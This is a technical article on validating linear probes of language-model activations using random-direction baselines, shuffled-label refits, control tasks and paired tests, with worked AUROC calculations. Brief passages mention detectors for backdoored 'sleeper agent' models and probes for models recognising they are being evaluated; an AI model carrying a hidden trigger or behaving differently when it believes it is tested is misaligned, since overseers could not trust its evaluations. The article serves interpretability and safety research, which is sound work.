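# Random-direction baselines and paired Wilcoxon tests for validating linear probes

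## Linear probes and the need for a baseline

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The probe projects these activations onto one learned direction to measure a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt looks like a safety test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio with introducing the method in 2016. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, which makes it easy to overinterpret their results. As a safeguard, researchers can use a random-direction baseline, scoring the same data along a randomly drawn direction and checking how much better the learned one does. A paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test is one way to judge whether the gap, measured item by item, is larger than chance would produce.

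### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the Meta model that Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, worked with, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, can write the state after layer ℓ as

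h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

This running total is the residual stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes it as a shared pathway that the modules read from and write back to. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position while the model processes an input.

The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to look for a concept along a straight line in that space. It holds that a concept can correspond to a direction, and that the projection onto this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, in which some concepts work this way, and list counterexamples to the strong version, in which all do. Truth is a much-studied candidate. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) presents a one-layer toy model in which a truth direction appears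 during training. True statements in the training data tend to occur near other true statements, so separating true from false helps the model predict the next words.

Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe for the concept "this statement is true". She collects 1,000 short statements, half of them true, and runs each through a model with 4,096-dimensional activations. She records the activation over the closing full stop at a middle layer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the same position after finding that replacing a false statement's activations there with those from a true version shifted the model's verdict. They also trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. The same split here gives 800 statements for training and 200 for testing, 100 true and 100 false.

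### Two ways to make a direction

The simpler recipe is difference in means. The researcher averages the activations of the 400 true training statements, averages those of the 400 false ones, and subtracts:

w = μ(true) − μ(false).

There is nothing to optimise. Logistic regression instead searches for weights w and an offset b such that the probabilities

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a(x) + b)))

fit the training labels as closely as possible, where a(x) is the activation for statement x.

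Marks and Tegmark explain why difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions. In a simplified example, an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the second is 0, and an unrelated feature, such as the topic, adds a varying amount f to both. True statements are then at (1 + f, f) and false ones at (−1 + f, f). If f has the same average in both classes, difference in means recovers the first axis, which represents truth, but f still shifts the scores. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels f and gives every true statement a score of +1 and every false one −1, but is 45 degrees away from the truth axis. Multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix makes the same correction. Marks and Tegmark prove that this gives the logistic regression direction when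 data is unlimited and both classes have the same covariance.

### Scores, AUROC and log loss

Whichever recipe produced w, the score of a statement is the dot product

s(x) = w·a(x).

The probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in the activation by the matching weight and adds up the products to get the score s(x). It labels a statement true if s(x) is above a threshold t and false otherwise. For difference in means, the natural threshold is the midpoint between the two projected class means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used this threshold for a truth probe on medical questions.

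Accuracy depends on the threshold t, and a badly placed threshold can make a good direction look useless. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. The curve plots the share of true statements that the probe labels true against the share of false statements that it labels true, as the threshold varies. As *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data Using Sufficient Summary Statistics* notes, citing Hanley and McNeil, the area equals the probability of correctly ranking a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false statement. With 100 true and 100 false statements there are 10,000 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.82 means that the true statement scores higher in 8,200 of them, counting each tie as half. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

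An item-by-item test needs a number for each statement, which log loss provides and AUROC does not. If the probe assigns probability p to "true", the loss is −ln p when the statement is true and −ln(1 − p) when it is false. For a true statement, the loss is 0.105 at p = 0.9 and 4.6 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.5, it is 0.693 whether the statement is true or false. Logistic regression minimises the average log loss over the training set, usually with a penalty on large weights. A difference-in-means score is not a probability, so the researcher must first convert it by fitting a slope and an offset on the training data. She must do the same for any random direction to make the comparison fair.

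All of these figures are meaningful only when measured on held-out data, meaning statements that were not used to make the probe. With 4,096 weights and 800 training statements, logistic regression can almost always split the training set perfectly, even when the labels are shuffled. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared random and real labels for a probe that separates reasoning questions from factual-recall questions. The probe scored an AUROC of 0.48 on held-out questions when trained on random labels and 1.00 when trained on the real ones.

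### Why 0.82 needs a comparison

Suppose the truth probe reaches an AUROC of 0.82 on the 200 held-out statements. If the scores had no relation to the labels, AUROC on a test set of this size would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.82 is nearly eight standard deviations above chance. But beating chance is a weak test. It shows only that the activations differ in some way between the two sets of sentences, which hardly anyone doubts, and leaves open what that difference is.

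Nabi's first dataset contrasted competition mathematics problems with short factual questions, and prompt length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.994. Matching the lengths reduced that to 0.66, but a classifier that used only the prompts' vocabulary still reached 0.991, so the probe's perfect score is almost no evidence that it detected anything more. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models resolve conflicting instructions, compares its best probe with a classifier trained on surface metadata instead of with chance. The probe peaks at 0.97, 17 points above that baseline.

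Truth can be confounded with plausible wording. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability the model gave the text, and of −0.63 once they inserted "not". A probe trained only on the plain statements might therefore be detecting likely text. To check, they trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and those probes did worse than chance on some datasets where probability and truth diverge. This comparison showed that truth was not just plausibility in their models, which a score of 0.82 on one dataset could not have shown by itself.

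A separate worry is that true and false activations may lie so far apart that almost any direction separates them. Barez and colleagues describe such a case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for "sleeper agents", models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour. They took the direction from generic contrasts, such as answering yes or no to a question about doing something dangerous, and got an AUROC above 0.99. They explained that the two groups of activations were distinct enough for many directions to separate them. If so, the high score is real but owes little to the particular direction chosen.

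Random directions address this worry. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports numbers close to the invented ones here. Its probe for distinguishing test prompts from real deployment prompts scored 0.814 on 120 held-out items, while ten random directions at the same layer averaged 0.476 ± 0.102. The gap is clear but slightly overstated, because 0.814 is the highest score among the layers on those same 120 items. The classification threshold also came from these items, so the reported balanced accuracy of 0.767 is probably optimistic too. How widely the scores of random directions vary depends on the geometry of the activations.

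Every such comparison needs a null hypothesis, which states that the claimed effect is absent. Here, the null hypothesis is that the probe direction has no advantage over the random direction on the test statements. The one-sided alternative is that the probe direction does better. A one-sided test is enough if the researcher would treat a worse-than-random probe as a plain failure, but she has to choose it before seeing the results.

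*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null, were correct. Suppose the probe has the lower log loss on 120 of the 200 test statements and the random direction has the lower log loss on the other 80. If each statement were an independent fair coin toss, the probe would win 120 or more about 3 times in 1,000, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.003. A two-sided test would double it. The Wilcoxon test also takes account of how large the differences are. The 0.003 is not the probability that the null is true. A small p-value also doesn't show which assumption failed because, as Greenland and colleagues stress, it tests all of them at once, including here the independence of the 200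 statements.

### Three claims a probe might support

Now suppose the truth probe survives all this, with a held-out score of 0.82 that neither surface features nor random directions can match. What has the researcher learned? *Probing Classifiers* (2021) already observed that people take good probe performance as a sign of several different things. At least three claims need separating:

- **Readability:** someone can read the concept from the activations.
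- **Direction:** this particular direction carries the concept.
- **Use:** the model relies on what lies along the direction when it produces its output.

Once the obvious confounders are controlled for, a held-out score most directly measures readability. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has any causal role.

The claim about direction is stronger than the claim about readability. In the two-number example above, both (1, 0) and (1, −1) pick up truth, but only one of them is the axis along which truth moves the activation. Nabi found that a distinction can stay readable while its direction changes. After reinforcement learning, the difference-in-means direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453 with the one from before training (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one), yet a newly fitted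 probe still scored 1.00. Even a direction that demonstrably changes behaviour need not be the only one. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may represent refusal, for example, across several layers and components.

To test whether a network uses a probe's direction, a researcher has to intervene in the network. Marks and Tegmark added their probe directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answers moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on city statements, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77. The two kinds of probe classified the statements with very similar accuracy, so nobody could have predicted this gap from the accuracies. The gap was much smaller in the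 70B model, where the scores were 0.55 and 0.58.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) got a different kind of mixed result in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They tested probes for "this is an evaluation" on 200 held-out prompts, 100 of each class, and the best layer scored above 0.7 in all six models. A random-probe control suggested that the separation was specific to the concept. But each class came from a single dataset, so the learned probe may have picked up some other difference between the datasets, which a random probe cannot rule out. The probe's score on a prompt correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with whether the model mentioned being tested. Even so, pushing the activations along the probe's direction made such mentions more common in the models they steered.

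In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) steered a small model that had to recall which task went with which name. Steering towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random direction of the same length. They take this as evidence that the intervention has a specific effect, but they don't infer that the unmodified model uses the same direction. They also warn against concluding, when the probe is right and the model is wrong, that the model lost the information before answering. Suppose a model chooses between answers 0 and 1 by the larger of two output scores. The score for 0 is always 0, and the score for 1 is −1 when 1 is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always answers 0, even though the information needed to identify the right answer is still present in the second score.

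Removing the direction is a more direct test of use than adding it. The researcher subtracts each activation's component along w and checks whether performance drops. A large drop suggests that the model was relying on the information, provided the removal did not damage other concepts. Barez and colleagues caution that if performance does not drop, the model may have a redundant copy of the information elsewhere.

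## How a random direction scores

A random direction serves as a baseline for the truth probe, and its score depends mostly on whether the classes differ along the directions in which the activations vary a lot. On some datasets nearly every random direction has an AUROC close to 0.5, while on others a random direction can separate the classes almost as well as a trained probe.

### Drawing a direction

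To draw a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, the researcher draws 4,096 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. These form a vector g, which she divides by its length:

u = g / |g|.

Heidari and colleagues drew their random probes this way, with a new one for each model and layer. The probability density of g is proportional to exp(−|g|²/2), which depends on the length of g but not its direction, so u is equally likely to land anywhere on the unit sphere. Some other methods favour certain directions. For example, drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 in two dimensions produces too many diagonal directions, because a square extends further towards its corners than its sides.

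How closely does u line up with a fixed direction, such as the true truth direction v? If v also has length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is the dot product u·v. Rotate the coordinates so that v is the first axis, and the cosine is just u₁, the first coordinate of u. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore

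1/√d = 1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016,

and its average is 0, since positive and negative values are equally likely. *TACO* (2026), which uses random directions to adapt video-recognition models, has the same result for a vector e of any length: its squared projection onto u averages |e|²/d. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, gives the whole distribution. The squared cosine follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. At d = 4,096 the cosine itself is very nearly normal, so about 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031 with v. Fewer than one in a billion get beyond 0.1 in either direction.

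The 1/√d rule needs at least one of the two vectors to be uniformly random, so it can fail badly when both come from inside a model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared what one layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream at one token with what the next layer adds at a different token. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 1/64 given by the rule, because the additions cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.06 between two such vectors is less than two standard deviations from zero, whereas it would be almost four for a uniformly random direction.

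### From direction to AUROC

A direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction can still be useful for detecting truth, because AUROC depends on the gap between the classes relative to the noise along the same direction.

Let Δ = μ(true) − μ(false) be the difference between the class means, and let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much activations of the same class vary and which coordinates vary together. Along a direction w, true statements score w·Δ higher than false ones on average, and the scores within each class have variance wᵀΣw. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives

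d' = w·Δ / √(wᵀΣw).

This quantity, pronounced "d-prime", has nothing to do with the dimension d. It is the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations.

If the scores are normal within each class, the score of a random true statement minus that of a random false one is normal too, with mean w·Δ and variance 2wᵀΣw (one wᵀΣw from each statement). AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

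AUROC = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A d' of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, a d' of 1 gives 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 4 gives 0.998.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves this textbook formula and checks it on real probes. The proof requires the scores to be normal, but not the activations. If the two classes have different covariances, Σ can be their average. Most of the measured score distributions were close enough to normal, with 73% having a skewness within ±0.5 and 79% having a kurtosis within ±1. The AUROCs of probes on three language models also lay close to the theoretical curve. The paper also restates Fisher's result that the best possible direction is Σ⁻¹Δ, the corrected difference in means from the previous section, whose d' is √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ).

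For a random direction, the top and bottom of d' are easy to estimate separately. The squared gap (w·Δ)² averages |Δ|²/d. The variance wᵀΣw averages tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ), the trace, is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The two factors of 1/d cancel, which leaves

typical d'² ≈ |Δ|² / tr(Σ).

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, uses this approximation to explain why arbitrary directions can detect a concept. A random direction's score depends on the gap between the class means relative to the total variance. The number of dimensions does not affect the score by itself.

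### Three worked cases

Suppose first that the activations in each class have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the class means are 4 apart. The best direction points along Δ, so d' = 4 and the AUROC is 0.998. For any other direction, d' is 4 times its cosine with Δ. A random direction typically has a cosine of 1/64, which makes d' = 0.0625 and the AUROC 0.518, or 0.482 if the cosine is negative. Across random directions, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.018. The best of 1,000 random directions would typically reach about 0.56.

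With 200 held-out statements, the researcher could hardly see that scatter. If a direction has no relation to the labels, its measured AUROC on m true and n false statements has a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

which gives the earlier figure of about 0.04 for 100 of each. Adding the two sources of variation (as variances) gives a total of about 0.045, nearly all of it sampling noise. The random controls of Heidari and colleagues look like this case. They repeated the draw ten times, resampling the test prompts each time, and the scores stayed in a narrow band around 0.5 at every layer of all six models.

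If one coordinate instead has a within-class standard deviation of 64 and a class gap of 256, while the others keep a standard deviation of 1 and have no gap, the best direction uses the large coordinate alone. Its d' is 256/64 = 4, so its AUROC is still 0.998.

A typical random direction puts a weight of 1/64 on the large coordinate, which produces a gap of 256/64 = 4 between the classes' average scores. The same coordinate adds a within-class variance of (64/64)² = 1, and the other 4,095 coordinates together add just under 1 more. So d' = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and the AUROC is Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. With a weight of −1/64, the AUROC is about 0.02. The direction with weight 1/64 is 89 degrees from the best one but separates the classes nearly as well. The weight varies between draws, but half of all random directions score above 0.94 or below 0.06, and only about 15% score between 0.3 and 0.7.

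Anisotropy, the concentration of variance in a few directions, doesn't always help random directions. If the noisy coordinate keeps its standard deviation of 64 but loses its class gap, and one of the ordinary coordinates gets a gap of 4 instead, a random direction picks up the extra noise without the extra signal. Its typical AUROC is then 0.51 or 0.49, closer to chance than in the equal-variance case.

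| Case (d = 4,096) | Best direction | Typical random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal variance, gap of 4 | 0.998 | 0.52 or 0.48 |
| One dominant coordinate, which has the gap | 0.998 | 0.98 or 0.02 |
| One dominant coordinate, gap elsewhere | 0.998 | 0.51 or 0.49 |

A researcher who looked only at her best probe could not tell these cases apart.

### The sign problem

The last column has two values in each row because a direction w and its opposite −w rank the statements in reverse order. Reversing the order makes every correctly ranked true–false pair wrong, and vice versa, so if w has an AUROC of A, −w has an AUROC of 1 − A. This holds whether or not the data are normally distributed. A uniform draw is equally likely to produce a direction or its opposite, so the expected AUROC of a random direction is exactly 0.5 for any model, concept or dataset.

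An average near 0.5 over many random directions therefore doesn't show that they fail to separate the classes. The average is also 0.5 in the second case above, and only the spread differs, with a standard deviation of about 0.40 instead of 0.018. In the controls of Heidari and colleagues, the narrowness of the band supports their conclusion, since its centre would have been near 0.5 anyway.

The ten random directions in the earlier example of test and deployment prompts averaged 0.476 ± 0.102. Symmetry explains why the mean is close to 0.5. If the ±0.102 is a standard deviation, it is about twice the 0.053 expected from sampling noise with 120 evenly split items, so some of the directions probably did pick up a difference between the two kinds of prompt.

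To summarize how well random directions do in a single figure, the researcher has to fix the sign of each direction, and the fair way is to use the training data. She computes the AUROC of u on the 800 training statements, flips u if the result is below 0.5, and then scores the held-out statements. Over many draws, the average held-out AUROC is about 0.51 in the equal-variance case and about 0.88 in the case where the dominant coordinate has the gap. The learned probe has the same advantage, because the training labels determine which way it points. If she compares log losses instead, she doesn't need to flip u, because fitting the conversion to probabilities on the training data gives a negative slope to any direction that points the wrong way.

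Fixing the sign on the test data is quicker but biases the result upward, because it means reporting the larger of A and 1 − A, which is never below 0.5. With 100 statements in each class, a direction unrelated to the labels would average about 0.53. That bias of about 0.03 is small next to 0.88, but it is larger than the effect of a random direction in the equal-variance case.

### How uneven real activations are

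In the second case, the dominant coordinate accounts for 83% of the total variance, including the variance due to the gap between the classes. Some real layers are even more lopsided. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the share of variance along the first principal component, the single direction in which activations vary most, using 65,705 activations from 88 articles in the small language model Pythia-160M. The share was 5% at the input embedding, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 4, and it stayed above 87% until layer 8. After the final normalisation step it was 6%. In untrained copies of the model it was about 4% to 5% throughout, so the concentration comes from training.

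Random directions may therefore behave quite differently at two layers of the same model. But the Pythia figures come from ordinary articles, while a probe's random baseline depends on the variance among the statements it scores and on whether that variance is related to truth.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes to separate true from false statements using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 4,096 dimensions. They measured how much of the variance at layer 25 lay along each probe's direction and along the perpendicular direction with the most variance. If the variance were equal in all directions, each would have 1/4,096 of the total, or 0.024%. For simple statements about which country a city is in, the truth direction had 17.01%, about 700 times that, and the perpendicular direction had 29.25%. Averaged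 over their nine tasks, the figures were 7.51% and 26.88%.

The 17% figure allows a rough estimate of the AUROC of a random direction. Suppose that all of this variance comes from the gap between true and false statements, and that the class means differ along no other direction. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the gap contributes a variance of |Δ|²/4, so |Δ|²/tr(Σ) is about 4 × 0.17/0.83 = 0.82 and d' is about 0.91. A typical random direction then has an AUROC of about 0.74 or 0.26. The actual d' would be lower if some of the 17% is variation among statements of the same class, and higher if the class means also differ in other directions.

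Arithmetic gives very different results in the same model at the same layer. For one-operation equations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", the truth direction had only 1.01% of the variance, while the largest perpendicular direction had 32.56%. The calculation now gives an AUROC of about 0.56 or 0.44. These activations are extremely anisotropic, but most of the variance has little to do with whether the equation is correct, as in the third worked case. A random baseline measured on city facts would therefore poorly predict the baseline for arithmetic.

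*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) summarises this unevenness as an effective dimensionality, which was below 100 for its truthfulness data from Llama-3.3-70B, in an activation space of 8,192 dimensions. Suppose that the activations in the equal-variance case vary equally in only 100 dimensions and not at all in the others, with the gap of 4 inside those 100. The part of a random direction that affects the scores then has a typical cosine of 1/10 with Δ, instead of 1/64. The standard deviation of the AUROC rises from 0.018 to about 0.11, even though no single coordinate dominates.

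### Measured scores

Noël compared the approximation |Δ|²/tr(Σ) with the scores of random directions. The task was to distinguish real user requests from multiple-choice test questions about the model's situation, with 400 items in all. Noël would expect the ratio to be about 1/d if the separation lay in just one direction, but the measured ratio was two to three orders of magnitude larger. At one layer, the ratio implied an average AUROC of 0.570 for random directions, and the observed average was 0.599. Both averages replace any score below 0.5 with one minus that score. With 400 evenly split items, this would raise the average for pure noise to only about 0.52, so most of the excess over 0.5 is real.

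Still, the formula did not explain the differences between models. The ratio varied by a factor of 8.2 across models, while the observed AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. Noël therefore treats the formula as an order-of-magnitude account and suggests two reasons for the mismatch. Multiple-choice questions and free-form requests have unequal covariances, and the variance at one layer may not represent the layers that matter for the published scores.

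Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found a far wider spread. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct short biographies, each with one wrong year, and asked it to split them into separate claims, allowing it to correct mistakes. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the wrong one in 62. Yen then drew 1,000 uniformly random directions at each layer and measured how well they separated the two groups of claims. At layer 28, the middle 95% of the scores ran from 0.09 to 0.91. Sampling noise for groups of this size would produce a range of only about 0.41 to 0.59.

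The range is almost perfectly symmetrical around 0.5, as it should be, and reporting only the average would have hidden it. In this experiment, a lucky random direction could easily match a probe with an AUROC of 0.85. Yen thinks it plausible that high-variance directions happen to separate these small, structured groups, but did not test that explanation. It would fit Yen's finding that a probe trained on the claims themselves scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer, which shows that the groups were very easy to tell apart.

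### Random probes and the search for truth without labels

Random probes played a part in an early dispute over contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find a truth direction without labels. CCS gives the model each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers, and looks for a direction along which the two activations get confident and opposite scores. The procedure does not identify which end of the direction means "true", so the evaluation swapped all the predictions if fewer than half were correct.

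Fabien Roger tested the accuracy of CCS probes with random, untrained weights on GPT-J and UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained specially for question answering. He used only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the "easy" ones, the random probes averaged 75%. Without the swap, the average would have been about 50% by symmetry. But on a test set of reasonable size, the swap alone could not raise chance-level probes to 75%, so many random directions must have separated true from false answers fairly well, in one order or the other.

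Roger concluded that CCS did better than random, but not by a huge margin, and that later work should compare itself with random probes instead of with 50%. Burns agreed about the baseline but considered the margin larger, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors fivefold, from 25% to 5%. Burns also found it unsurprising that random probes did well on UnifiedQA and on the easiest datasets, such as film reviews, and doubted that they would do so on most models and datasets. Later measurements partly support this doubt. Random directions stayed near chance in all six models that Heidari and colleagues tested, but Yen's experiment shows that random directions can score well on newer models too.

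Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and found at least 20 directions with similar accuracy. Yet when Roger removed only the direction between the class means from the activations, even probes trained with labels fell to chance accuracy. Burns's best guess was that many different planes can divide two well-separated clusters.

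The case with one dominant coordinate shows how both findings can be true together. Removing that coordinate removes the entire difference between the classes. But the rows of a scaled Hadamard matrix (a square array of plus and minus ones with perpendicular rows) give 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions that each put a weight of 1/64 or −1/64 on it. Each direction has an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.02. They all separate the classes using the same coordinate, so having many accurate perpendicular probes doesn't show that the model has many separate representations of truth.

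Roger later co-authored *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic's fellowship programme that includes a random probe as a standard baseline. The benchmark tests methods for getting correct answers out of a model with no labels, or with labels only for easier tasks. The researchers drew the random probe uniformly from the unit sphere. As with CCS, its score for an item was the difference between two projected activations, one with a positive answer at the end of the prompt and one with a negative answer. They chose the sign that produced the higher AUROC, so the probe's AUROC could not fall below 0.5.

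The random probe did not do well on the benchmark's most realistic task, telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only one method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It was a probe trained on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and it reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. The random probe scored no higher than 0.75, even though the imbalance couldn't affect it because it uses no training data.

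A second dataset contained political statements with two sets of labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Even with prompts about accuracy, the predictions of every method except one family of ensembles matched political leaning better than accuracy. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature is most salient to the model. The formula for d' makes this fairly precise for a random direction. Both sets of labels apply to the same activations, so the total variance is about the same, and random directions tend to score higher on the labels with the larger gap between class means. If a probe trained without labels also scores well on political leaning, much of that score may not come from the training.

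Canavan and colleagues also combined 128 or 256 random probes into ensembles. They worried that the few probes pointing in high-variance directions would dominate the total, so they tried rescaling every probe's scores to the same variance. On mathematics problems with a misleading hint about which answer a professor preferred, this made performance worse, possibly because the high-variance directions were the ones with useful information about the answer, as in the second worked case.

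## What beating a random direction shows

Suppose the researcher fixes the sign of each of 1,000 random directions on the training data, then scores her 200 held-out statements along each direction. None of the directions scores above 0.70, and her truth probe scores 0.82. This supports the fairly narrow claim that the probe's direction separates true from false statements better than a random direction does. Other baselines test the claims this leaves open.

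### The argument and its premises

The case for using a random direction has three premises:

1. The claim is about the direction: w separates true from false statements better than a direction chosen without the labels.
2. Replacing w with a random direction u changes nothing else. The model, layer, token position, statements, projection and metric all stay the same.
3. If only one thing changes, and the score changes by more than sampling noise would explain, then that one thing is responsible.

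It follows that the gap comes from the choice of direction.

The argument is valid and rules out some other explanations for a probe's high score. If almost any direction could separate true statements from false ones, or if a scoring bug inflated every AUROC, the random directions would score well too. Heidari and colleagues ran their random probes to check that the test set itself had not produced the separation.

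The same reasoning applies to steering, where the random vector also keeps the size of the push fixed. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction that changed how often models declined to answer. Random vectors of the same length had no clear systematic effect, so the paper attributes the change to the direction's orientation rather than the size of the push. However, this control used only one generation run.

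But the argument doesn't explain why w is the better choice, and there are three objections to reading more into the result.

### Three objections

The researcher fitted the probe to 800 labels but used them only to set the sign of the random direction. This difference doesn't matter for a claim about the direction, because w would have the same held-out score however she had obtained it. Fitting by itself also doesn't help on new data, as Nabi's probe showed when it scored 0.48 after training on random labels. But the difference can make the comparison unfair if the held-out statements aren't really new. For example, if statements about the same city are on both sides of the split and most statements about Paris are true, a fitted probe can gain by recognising Paris, which a random direction could do only by luck.

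Surface features are a more serious problem. If true statements tend to be longer, a direction that tracks length will also beat random directions. That result is correct, since length does help separate the labels, but it doesn't show whether a probe tracks truth or length. The researcher needs another control to distinguish them.

The remaining objection is that a uniform draw may miss the few directions in which activations vary most. *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026), which studies the vectors that represent words, says that beating uniformly random data is weak evidence by itself, because such data have none of the real data's structure. The paper's main null instead keeps the real data's mean and covariance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own control, which compared removing a small set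 of directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning with removing a random set of the same size. In a 5,120-dimensional space, k random directions carry only about k/5,120 of the activations' squared length, and the chosen ones carried much more. The comparison therefore can't show whether the effect is specific to the chosen directions or would occur with any directions that the model uses heavily.

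The researcher could address this objection by drawing random directions with the same covariance as the activations. When the class gap is in one dominant coordinate, these directions typically score about 0.998 or 0.002, compared with 0.98 or 0.02 for uniform ones. But when the gap is in an ordinary coordinate, they pick up more irrelevant noise than uniform directions and score closer to 0.5, which makes the baseline easier to beat.

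### Shuffled labels with refitting

A researcher can shuffle the labels and refit the probe from scratch many times to see what her fitting procedure produces without a real signal. Jalal-Kamali (2026) did this in *From Behavior to Mechanism* with a probe that predicted whether Llama 3.3 70B would answer a request or ask for clarification. The probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it could easily have fitted noise. Each of the 200 shuffled runs per layer repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty. The real probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) peaked at 0.866, and from layer 16 onward the probe beat every shuffled run.

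What the comparison shows depends on which labels the researcher shuffles. If she shuffles all 1,000, the test labels lose any relation to the activations, and the refitted probes score 0.5, give or take 0.04, regardless of the activations' geometry. If the original probe beats them, the labels and the activations are related.

If she shuffles only the 800 training labels and keeps the real test labels, the result again depends on the geometry of the activations. A difference in means from shuffled labels is a sum of activations with random signs, so it tends to point towards high-variance directions. When the dominant coordinate has the class gap, the difference points mostly along that coordinate and scores about 0.998 or 0.002. Roughly half of the shuffled probes would tie with the real one, even though the classes are easy to tell apart. This version tests whether the real probe's direction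 stands out from others that the same method could have produced.

Neither version controls for surface features. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, probes trained on shuffled labels scored just under 0.5, but the metadata classifier reached 0.800. Surface features could therefore account for about 30 of the 47 points by which the real probe beat the shuffled-label probes.

### Control tasks

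Ordinary label shuffling destroys any regularity that a probe could memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control that keeps a fixed link between words and labels. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be a preposition in both the training and test sentences. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

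A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar. In the truth example, the researcher could give each city a random label and use it for every statement about that city. If the probe learned those labels well, it could also have learned which cities appear mostly in true statements.

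Hewitt and Liang also found that a control task and an untrained network can support opposite conclusions. A linear probe tagged 96.6% of words correctly on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, and 96.3% on an untrained network with the same word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words). The small difference suggests that training added almost nothing. But the selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising words and more on something the network had learned.

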